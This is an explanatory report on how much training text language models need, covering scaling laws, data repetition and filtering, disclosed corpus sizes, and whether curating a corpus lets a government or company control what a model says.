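# How much text language models need, and how far choosing that text controls what they say

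## How a model learns from text, and where its answers can be controlled

A large language model predicts text. Developers build one by running trillions of words, most of them from the public web, through a neural network and adjusting the network until it predicts them well. The finished model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Almost everything it can say about history, chemistry or politics comes from the text it learned from, so choosing that text seems a natural way to control what it says. A government might want a model whose training text contains no forbidden account of an event, and a company might want one that cannot explain how to culture a pathogen. Whether choosing the text achieves these aims, and how much ability the model loses as a result, depends on how training works and what else shapes the model's answers.

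### Predicting the next token

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". A model takes these words and returns a probability for each possible next word. In the book's simplified example, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating these steps many times to produce a chatbot's answer. If the program draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

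Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The ratio differs between languages. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in 12 words of German, for example. So a trillion tokens of English may not be the same amount of writing as a trillion tokens of Chinese.

Training stores what a model learns in its parameters, the numbers inside the network. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and the largest models now have trillions. Before training, the model's predictions are close to random. Training compares the model's prediction at each position in a passage of real text with the token that actually follows, and computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82,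 and if it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The average loss on text held back from training is a general measure of how well a model predicts, and lower is better. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict this average loss from the number of parameters and the amount of text.

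This procedure does not separate facts from attitudes. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model learns a little arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is" and its continuation, and learns to associate professors with men if "he" follows "The professor said that" often enough. It learns both by adjusting the same parameters in the same way. A developer who wants the model to learn the arithmetic but not the association has to choose the text accordingly or train the association away afterwards.

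Training takes a great deal of computation. A common estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers publish their data and methods at every stage, which most developers do not. Its larger version has 32 billion parameters and processed 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which works out to about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that this stage took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips.

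An epoch is one full pass over the training text. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained for slightly less than one epoch, but it still saw some texts several times because the developers had put multiple copies of them in the collection. The program code, for example, contains 137 billion unique tokens but takes up 409 billion tokens of the training text, or about three copies on average.

### From web page to corpus

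A model's corpus is all the text it trains on. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web for over a decade and gives the copies away. Its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of content.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 such crawls, up to the end of 2024. A program first extracts the running text from each page and discards the formatting code. Rules then remove pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A small classifier drops pages it labels as non-English. Deduplication then removes duplicates, which arise because crawlers revisit sites and sites copy from each other.

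| Step in building Olmo 3's web text | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rules on address, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty survives. The rules remove most of the documents, and deduplication then removes three quarters of the rest. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a newer English corpus from the same archive, with duplication on a similar scale to Olmo's. Removing exact copies cuts it from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of web addresses then removes only another 5.5 percent.

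The last row of the table involves the most judgment. Ettinger and colleagues sort the pages by machine into 24 topics, including "Politics", and give each page a quality score. The score comes from a classifier trained to distinguish good examples from ordinary web text. The good examples are mostly conversations with chatbots, instructions with their answers, and plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum, so "quality" here means something like resemblance to a helpful explanation.

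The developers decide how much of each topic to use by training many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters and its own mixture of topics, and testing them all. They then fit a regression that predicts test results from the mixture, and search for the mixture with the best predicted results. That mixture is weighted heavily toward science and software. Within a topic, they may include the best pages up to seven times and leave out the worst.

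The finished corpus has 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl supply 76 percent, academic PDFs 14 percent and code 7 percent, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04 percent. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 34,000 years to read it all, so software has to make nearly all the decisions about which pages to include, using rules that people can write and samples that people can check.

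Toward the end of pretraining, the developers trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, a much smaller and more carefully chosen collection than the earlier text, to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. More than half of this collection was synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote or rewrote. The stage took about a day and a half.

### Quality, topic and viewpoint

Developers select text for different purposes. Quality filtering removes noisy or uninformative text to make the model more capable, and most of the Olmo pipeline serves this purpose. Topic filtering removes text on a chosen subject so that the model does not learn it. Viewpoint selection adds or removes text based on the opinions or values it expresses. Its most complete form is an approved corpus, which contains only text that an authority has checked and accepted on political grounds.

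Developers can use the same tools for all of these purposes. A developer with Olmo's 24 topics could set the share of "Politics" to zero as easily as Ettinger and colleagues raised the share of science. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model that learned from English and Chinese web pages, describes a classifier for "sensitive content" in the same pipeline as the filters for spam, repetition and poor writing. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI says it filters out spam, adult content, hate speech and sites that aggregate personal information, which serves other aims as well as quality.

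Evidence that a filter works for one purpose does not show that it works for another, largely because different purposes allow for different errors. A quality filter can miss a twentieth of the junk and still improve the average page, so the model may well benefit. A topic filter that misses the same share could leave many thousands of pages on the unwanted subject, and only an experiment can show whether that is enough for a model to learn from. Viewpoints are harder still to detect, because a page that praises a government and a page that attacks it share most of their vocabulary and fall under the same topic. Ball and Hackemann (2026) make a similar distinction in *Position*, a paper on how censors could use the methods that make models safe. They write that keyword lists and blocked domains can remove particular facts or events, but that removing abstract ideas or viewpoints requires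 a filter that is itself a trained model and takes more skill to build.

Filters also take out things nobody meant to remove. Jurafsky and Martin point out that classifiers for toxic language often flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English. Removing text that really is toxic also removes examples that help a model recognize toxicity. Jurafsky and Martin add that models trained on the filtered text become somewhat less toxic, but also worse at recognizing toxicity.

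### Where a developer can step in

Changing the corpus is the slowest way to control a model's answers, because the model must be pretrained again, which OpenAI says can occupy a supercomputer for months. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3's full 56-day run, including later stages, cost $2.75 million in chip time. Olmo 3 is a fairly small model, and the figure excludes research costs. Ball and Hackemann call this kind of change "fundamental" because, they argue, a model cannot produce information missing from its corpus unless later training or the prompt supplies it. Continued pretraining is a cheaper variant that trains a finished model on additional text and leaves the original corpus unchanged.

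After pretraining, a model only continues text. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. In post-training, developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it on instructions with good responses, pairs of answers in which one is better, and problems whose solutions a program can check. They also teach it what to refuse. Post-training took about nine days for Olmo 3, including repeated trials, so a developer can redo it far more often than pretraining.

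How firmly post-training takes hold is less clear. Ball and Hackemann consider it shallower than a change to the corpus, since further training can undo it and clever prompts can get around it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the view that it is a removable filter over a neutral core, because post-training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, and the core was never neutral. Lin's example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, fits both accounts fairly well. Its refusals on political subjects are partly in the parameters, so they remain when someone downloads the model. Yet outside groups have trained many of those refusals away while keeping most of the model's ability to reason.

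A developer can also give instructions at run time through the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message and that sets its role and tone. Editing it costs almost nothing and takes effect at once, though not always as intended. Ball and Hackemann describe updates to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, that were apparently made through its system prompt. The updates included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", and they also led to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler.

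Filters on inputs and outputs are separate programs that check the user's message or the model's reply and can block it. They take some effort to build, but a developer can then switch them on or off without changing the model. *Financial Times* journalists, whose report Ball and Hackemann cite, saw the Chinese model Yi-large give an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. DeepSeek's own app also has such filters, but people who run the downloaded model on another machine don't get them.

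Many products also let the model search the web or a set of documents and add what it finds to the prompt. The model can then report things that were not in its training text, and whoever decides which sites the search covers has another way to influence the answers.

A refusal could come from any of these places and would look much the same to the user. If a model's parameters are public, researchers can test it without the controls added around it. Lin notes that outsiders cannot tell which of a closed model's responses come from its parameters and which from its filters.

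### Cowen's question

The economist Tyler Cowen considered this problem for China in a January 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Will Chinese LLMs be much worse?* China's rules on generative AI followed that August. Cowen granted that a developer could keep out talk of Tiananmen Square, but asked about the material around it, including the broader history of China, Japanese accounts of the war with Japan, economics blogs in English, and discussions of John Stuart Mill on free speech. He wondered how good the "censorship-passed body of training data" in Chinese is.

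News censors used to be able to control new writing and leave old writing in libraries, where few people would look at it. A language model produces new text from what it learned from old writing, so the old writing can now affect what people read even if few of them look it up.

Cowen thought that either China would end up with "a much worse set of LLMs" or its developers would "in essence anglicize most of what they learn". The first outcome assumes that the text left after censorship is too little or too poor to make a good model. The second assumes that a model trained on foreign text absorbs foreign ideas that developers cannot later remove.

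## What scaling laws say about fresh and repeated text

Cowen's first outcome, a much worse set of models, depends on how much a model's performance drops when it has less text to learn from. Researchers estimate this by fitting a scaling law to many small training runs and extrapolating to models they have not trained. Scaling laws include the number of tokens but not what the text is about, so they can be used to estimate the effect of a shortage of text but not the effect of leaving out particular subjects or opinions.

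### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that the loss L roughly follows the formula

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict the next word of ordinary writing with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink.

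The constants in the original paper are slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colors of the dots in one of the original charts, and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these, doubling the text cuts the third term by about 22 percent, however much text there was to start with.

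Training compute C is about 6ND, so for a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. Substituting D = C/6N into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N<sup>α</sup> = βB/D<sup>β</sup>

At this point, making the model 1 percent larger would reduce the loss as much as adding 1 percent more text. The best N therefore grows as C<sup>β/(α+β)</sup> and the best D as C<sup>α/(α+β)</sup>. Because α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half, so a developer with four times the compute should double both the model size and the amount of text. This keeps the ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter.

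Earlier developers had put most of their extra compute into larger models. They followed a 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues, which implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this result partly to Kaplan's use of the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. They tested their own formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a large exam covering academic subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

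Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a dense trillion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 220 times Gopher's compute budget. Their second method gives 26.5 trillion tokens. The faulty formula gives 94.1 trillion, and the corrected constants give about 16 trillion.

Suppose the developer has only one trillion tokens of acceptable text and uses each token once. With the corrected constants, the predicted loss rises from 1.88 to 1.93. Even this 0.05 increase means the model would predict text only about as well as one with 170 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, which takes about a thirtieth of the compute of the full trillion-parameter run. A larger model would not close the gap, because the third term would keep the predicted loss above 1.90 even with unlimited parameters.

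The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also depends on the text. Bi and colleagues (2024), cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the best ratio is lower when the text is of higher quality. A small, clean corpus may therefore support a somewhat larger model than the usual rule implies.

### Why developers train past the optimum

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers also pay to run their models. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training, running it has taken as much computation as training it.

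A smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on more text. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a 35-billion-parameter model needs about 3.2 trillion tokens, two and a half times as many, to match a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion. Training the smaller model takes about 26 percent more compute, but running it takes half as much. Developers with enough text usually train a smaller model on more of it, which they call overtraining. The larger Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual figure at around 2,000 for models that have to be cheap to run.

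The case for small models is stronger for reasoning systems, which may try a problem many times before answering. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fixed a budget for these attempts, so that a model half the size could make twice as many. They looked for the combination of model size, amount of training text and number of attempts most likely to produce at least one correct answer. The best models were much smaller and more heavily overtrained than the Chinchilla law suggests. The researchers fitted their formulas to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters, tested on simple tasks, so the size of the effect for frontier models is uncertain.

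It is also unclear how well the Chinchilla formula works this far from the ratio of 20. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) gives evidence that scaling is predictable at ratios from 5 to 640. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that quality keeps improving at much higher ratios, but that the usual fitting procedure overstates the benefit of extra text in the most extreme runs. According to *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025), formulas fitted only to runs near the Chinchilla ratio make poor predictions for overtrained models.

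A developer who is short of text does better to train a model larger than the rule suggests than to save money by overtraining. The larger model makes up for part of the missing text but costs more for every answer.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router that picks one or a few of them for each token. The active parameters, those that process a given token, determine the compute, while the total parameters determine how much memory the model occupies. "Twenty tokens per parameter" is therefore ambiguous, since for a model with a trillion total parameters and 50 billion active ones, it could mean 20 trillion tokens or one trillion.

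Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula that includes the number of experts to more than 280 runs. For a budget of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and is trained on 88.6 billion tokens. With 32 experts, the best model has 12.2 billion active parameters and is trained on 136.9 billion tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also reports that as a smaller share of the model is active, the best number of active parameters falls and the best total number of parameters rises.

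Mixture-of-experts models need more text than dense models for the same training compute, but the factor varies. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that going from a dense model to 32 experts multiplies the best amount of text by 2.6 at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and by 1.5 at 10<sup>22</sup>. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters in total, so the answer for a trillion-parameter model is a guess. Their dense models did best with about 5 tokens per parameter at these budgets, which is a reason not to treat 20 tokens per parameter as a constant for every corpus and training method.

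### Repeating a corpus that cannot grow

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new, but a developer with a fixed corpus can train on it several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this helps by training more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. In one comparison at the largest size, a model trained four times on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

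To describe the results, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an "effective" amount of text:

D′ = U + U R\* (1 − e<sup>−R/R\*</sup>)

D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text, U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R\* is a constant fitted to the runs. When R is small, D′ is close to the number of tokens processed, so repeated text is worth almost as much as fresh text. Each further repetition is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. As R grows, D′ approaches U(1 + R\*) but never exceeds it. Muennighoff and colleagues found that R\* was about 15, so repeating a corpus without limit could be worth at most as much as fresh text 16 times its size.

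That ceiling is uncertain. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to their own runs on corpora of 0.5 to 2.6 billion tokens, and got 4.4 for ordinary dense models. The early epochs look similar under both estimates, but the ceiling is two thirds lower under theirs.

| Epochs | Effective text, as a multiple of the corpus, if R\* = 15 | If R\* = 4.4 |
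|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| No limit | 16 | 5.4 |

Some of the difference may come from the choice of runs. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs that got worse with repetition from their fit, which would tend to make repetition look more valuable.

Repeating a very small corpus many times can still help if enough compute is available. With 100 million tokens, roughly what remains of one web corpus in Basque or Slovenian after filtering, the Chinchilla optimum is a model of about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues got their best loss by multiplying both the model size and the number of epochs by 20 to 60, which took about 7,000 times the compute. They also tried filling part of the training budget with Python code, and estimate that this can double the effective amount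 of text even when the tests contain only ordinary language.

### When repetition does harm

With enough repetition, real models get worse because they begin to memorize the training text and predict other text less accurately. This is called overfitting, and larger models are more prone to it on the same corpus. The effective-text formula does not capture this effect, because in it more repetition can never make a model worse.

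Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens as fully useful but add a separate penalty. The simplest version of their formula is

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/(U(1 + R))<sup>β</sup> + P R N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty rises with the number of extra epochs and with the number of parameters per unique token. A more detailed version, with four fitted constants, has a penalty that grows faster than in proportion to R, so each epoch does more damage than the last. Even the simple version fits the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than the original formula does.

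The two formulas also lead to different decisions. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gives 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, while the four-constant formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models. The smaller one had a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 19.3, and the larger one 17.7. They trace the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from other people's runs. When they refitted those constants to the runs in question, most of the disagreement disappeared.

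Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text without relying on a formula. For each model size, they trained models for one epoch on different amounts of fresh text and plotted loss against the amount of text. They then used the curve to find how much fresh text would have matched the loss of each repeated run. For example, if a billion tokens seen twice gives the same loss as 1.9 billion fresh tokens, the second epoch is worth 0.9 times as much as a billion fresh tokens. A second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text at every model size and training length in their main experiments.

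Later epochs are worth less. Chai and Xiong define a critical epoch count as the point where repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average, and find that it is approximately

2.7 (D/N)<sup>0.24</sup>

where D includes the repetitions. At 20 tokens per parameter this is between five and six epochs, and at 300 it is between ten and eleven. It hardly depends on model size if D/N stays the same. The count rises because the cost of repetition falls quickly as each parameter gets more unique text, while the benefit that fresh text would have brought falls more slowly. Heavily overtrained models can therefore tolerate more repetition.

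If the corpus is fixed, however, a larger model has less unique text per parameter and should be trained for fewer epochs. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When they instead increased the corpus in proportion to the model, the best number for web text stayed near 4.

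A fixed corpus limits both the size of a useful model and the number of useful epochs, because the extra loss from repetition depends almost entirely on R N/U, the product in the simple penalty above. With U fixed, a larger model or another epoch increases this product. At first the gains from size and training exceed the extra loss, so a developer with more compute should increase model size and epochs together, each roughly with the square root of the compute budget. Eventually the extra loss outweighs the gains, and within the range that Chai and Xiong tested, every way of using more compute raises the predicted loss. This happens at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs for 500 million unique tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs for a billion.

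Lovelace and colleagues saw something similar with 250 million tokens and standard training settings. Increasing the compute budget from 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations slightly worsened perplexity, from 22.9 to 23.1, even though they chose a new model size and number of epochs for the larger budget.

Chai and Xiong found that showing a model the same portion of the corpus several times in a row is far worse than going through the whole corpus before repeating any of it. Repetition becomes harmful sooner with code than with prose, probably because code is more predictable.

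A developer may repeat only a favored part of the corpus, as Olmo 3's developers did with their best web pages. A government could do the same with texts it wants a model to absorb. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues took 10 percent of the training tokens from a pool of repeated documents and varied the size of the pool. Intermediate pool sizes did the most damage. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated around 155 times, which wasted about a third of the training compute. A few repetitions of a large pool did much less harm. Chai and Xiong likewise found almost no harm when half the training text came from documents seen twice.

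### Getting more from a small corpus

These limits apply to particular training methods, and better methods can change them. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become if text were scarce and compute unlimited. They started with 200 million tokens of web text and first tried the standard approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model. Past a certain point, more repetition or a larger model raised the loss, and the lowest loss this approach reached was 3.75.

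They then increased weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step and so makes it harder for a model to memorize. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay, learning rate and epochs tuned together, performance kept improving with model size up to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest they tried. That model did as well as the standard approach would have with 2.1 times as much text.

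Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, which is called ensembling, helped further. This seems to work because each model learns different patterns from the same text. Using five models with 1.4 billion parameters each improved results as much as having 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that infinitely many models of infinite size would raise this figure to 5.17. They found a similar advantage with each corpus they tested, up to 1.6 billion tokens.

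Running several large models for every answer would be expensive, but a developer can train one small model to imitate the group. Kim and colleagues trained a model of 300 million parameters to imitate eight models of the same size, and it kept 83 percent of the group's improvement. In a separate test of continued pretraining on mathematics, eight models trained on 4 billion tokens had a slightly higher average score than one model trained on 73 billion.

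Other groups have found smaller gains that may add to these. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hide random parts of the input during training and estimate that this helps as much as having 1.3 times the unique text. Wu and colleagues hold half the parameters at zero and keep changing which half, which raises R\* from 4.4 to 6.9. Chai and Xiong split words into tokens differently on each pass, which reduces the damage from repetition at eight or more epochs but makes the model slightly worse at four or fewer.

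Results on weight decay weaken the idea of a fixed limit. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay in their main experiments, and they note that loss can keep falling as models grow with strong weight decay and ensembles. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cuts the repetition penalty by about 70 percent. In their runs with 250 million tokens, extra compute stopped helping under standard settings, but with strong weight decay, doubling the compute lowered perplexity from 21.7 to 20.3.

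To achieve this improvement, the five-model ensemble used on the order of ten thousand times as much compute as a single model of Chinchilla proportions trained on the same 200 million tokens. That is feasible when the corpus is tiny. Doing the same with a trillion tokens would take more than twenty times the compute of the trillion-parameter run described earlier, so a developer with a large but restricted corpus could adopt only part of the method.

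### From small models to large ones

All of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones it might be used to plan. Chai and Xiong's main grid covers models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, and its largest run used about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. The trillion-parameter run would take roughly half a million times as many. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to one billion parameters and say they cannot confirm its exponents at frontier scale. The largest models in any of these repetition studies, trained by Muennighoff and colleagues, have 8.7 billion parameters.

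Extrapolating this far assumes that the exponents stay the same. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their results, which suggests that the best models for very large budgets may be smaller than their formula predicts. Extrapolating also assumes that large developers train as the researchers did, although changing the weight decay alone has a large effect. In the experiments of Chai and Xiong, the largest useful model had about one parameter for every three unique tokens. If that proportion held for a trillion-token corpus, making dense models larger would stop helping at around 300 billion parameters. This is a rough guess based on two very small corpora.

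In studies with different training methods, and with models from 23 million to 8.7 billion parameters, a second epoch is nearly as good as fresh text, and about four epochs do little harm if the model is not too large for the corpus. A developer whose acceptable text falls short by a factor of two or three can probably make up most of the difference by repeating it. The evidence is much weaker for a factor of ten, and whether repetition alone could ever be enough depends on which estimate of R\* is right.

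The loss in these studies also measures how well a model predicts held-out text from much the same source as its training text. A model trained on an approved corpus could reach a low loss on other approved text and still predict foreign news or banned books poorly, and none of these formulas would reflect the difference.

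## How much text developers report using, and how much exists

The harm a shortage of text would do depends on how much developers use now and how much more they could collect. Developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish the size of their training corpora. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts for their best models, which are closed, although Google does for some small open models, such as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which was trained on 14 trillion tokens. The largest corpora in use may therefore be bigger than any described here.

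### Disclosed token counts

Most of the detailed figures come from technical reports published in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens for the larger of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models from Poolside, which makes models for programming, both trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, four of which share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) give 12.5 and 10 trillion for two Korean models. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) give 10.65 trillion for a small programming model from the software company JetBrains. An older report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

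| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 |
| Laguna M.1 | 226 billion | 23.4 billion | over 30 trillion | 1,300 |
| Laguna XS.2 | 33 billion | 3 billion | over 30 trillion | 10,000 |
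| *K2-Horizon*, 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 680 |
| *K2-Horizon*, 375B | 376 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 640 |
| *Kimi K2* | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 |
| *Motif 3* | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 950 |
| Mellum 2 | 12 billion | 2.5 billion | 10.65 trillion | 4,300 |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 670 |

Two models from 2025 used more text than any of these. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

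Every model in the table was trained on at least 24 times as many tokens per active parameter as the Chinchilla ratio of 20. Counting total parameters instead gives about 21 tokens per parameter for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and fewer than 16 for Kimi K2. The amount of text depends little on the size of the model. DeepSeek and Poolside each trained a large and a small model on almost the same amount, and the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on less text than the one with 3.7 billion parameters. Developers seem to assemble the best corpus they can and then use most of it for every model, whatever the formulas recommend for each size.

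### Why the counts are hard to compare

Each developer chooses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Motif's tokenizer has single tokens for common word pairs such as "of the", which reduces the number of tokens it needs. On English Wikipedia it averages 5.68 bytes per token, where a byte is one English letter or space, while DeepSeek-V4's averages 4.73. *Motif 3* estimates that the text in its 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of four other tokenizers. The difference varies with the language. For the same text, DeepSeek's tokenizer needs 59 percent more tokens than Motif's in Korean, but Motif's needs 20 percent more in Chinese.

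Most counts also include repeated text. Poolside drew its 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion unique ones, so the average text appeared about once. But Poolside found that it had trained M.1 on some favored collections too many times. Kojic and colleagues trained Mellum 2 on the same raw code three times, which accounts for 958 billion of its tokens. They repeated no collection more than four times because they found no further gain beyond that, which agrees with the experiments on much smaller models. Developers may also use only part of a pool, as when Solar Open 2's developers cut 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion.

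Some totals cover only the main stage of training. After 15.1 trillion tokens in that stage, the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on another 1.9 trillion in a stage devoted to long documents, reasoning and tasks for agents. Plans can also change during training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on another Korean model, describes a first stage planned for about 8 trillion tokens that ended after 6.4 trillion. Later stages brought the total to about 8.2 trillion.

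Token counts can also include images. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing images with text from early in that training. Including Kimi K2's original training, the total is about 30 trillion tokens, but an unknown share of them represents images.

The corpora differ most in the kind of text they contain. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens are synthetic, compared with about 13 percent of Laguna XS.2's. Much of the rest of a modern corpus is code and mathematics. Web text, including rewritten web pages, makes up only about a third of K2-Horizon's corpus, or roughly 7 trillion tokens. In Mellum 2's training, web and general-knowledge text fell from 70 percent of the text in the first phase to 23 percent in the last, which works out to about 5.9 trillion tokens overall.

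A censor would find little to object to in code or mathematics, so the text that needs political review is considerably smaller than the totals developers report, though still several trillion tokens. A developer with little acceptable writing about history and politics could also fill much of a corpus with code and mathematics. This would help the model with programming but leave it less text from which to learn about the world.

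### How much human text exists

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the "effective" stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock excludes text whose quality is too low for training, and counts the rest more than once because a model can usefully train on it several times.

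In 2022 the group had estimated far less good training text, around 10 trillion tokens, and forecast that developers would use it up by 2024. It had assumed that such text was about half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers later showed that carefully filtered web pages could make better training text than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues on repeating training text raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five. Together, these increases give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, the same order of magnitude as the published figure.

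Without repetition, the 300 trillion falls to between 60 and 150 trillion unique tokens. The adjustments for filtering and repetition are both judgments about how useful text is, so they depend on training methods as well as the size of the web. A better filter or a better way of repeating text would increase the stock even if people wrote nothing new.

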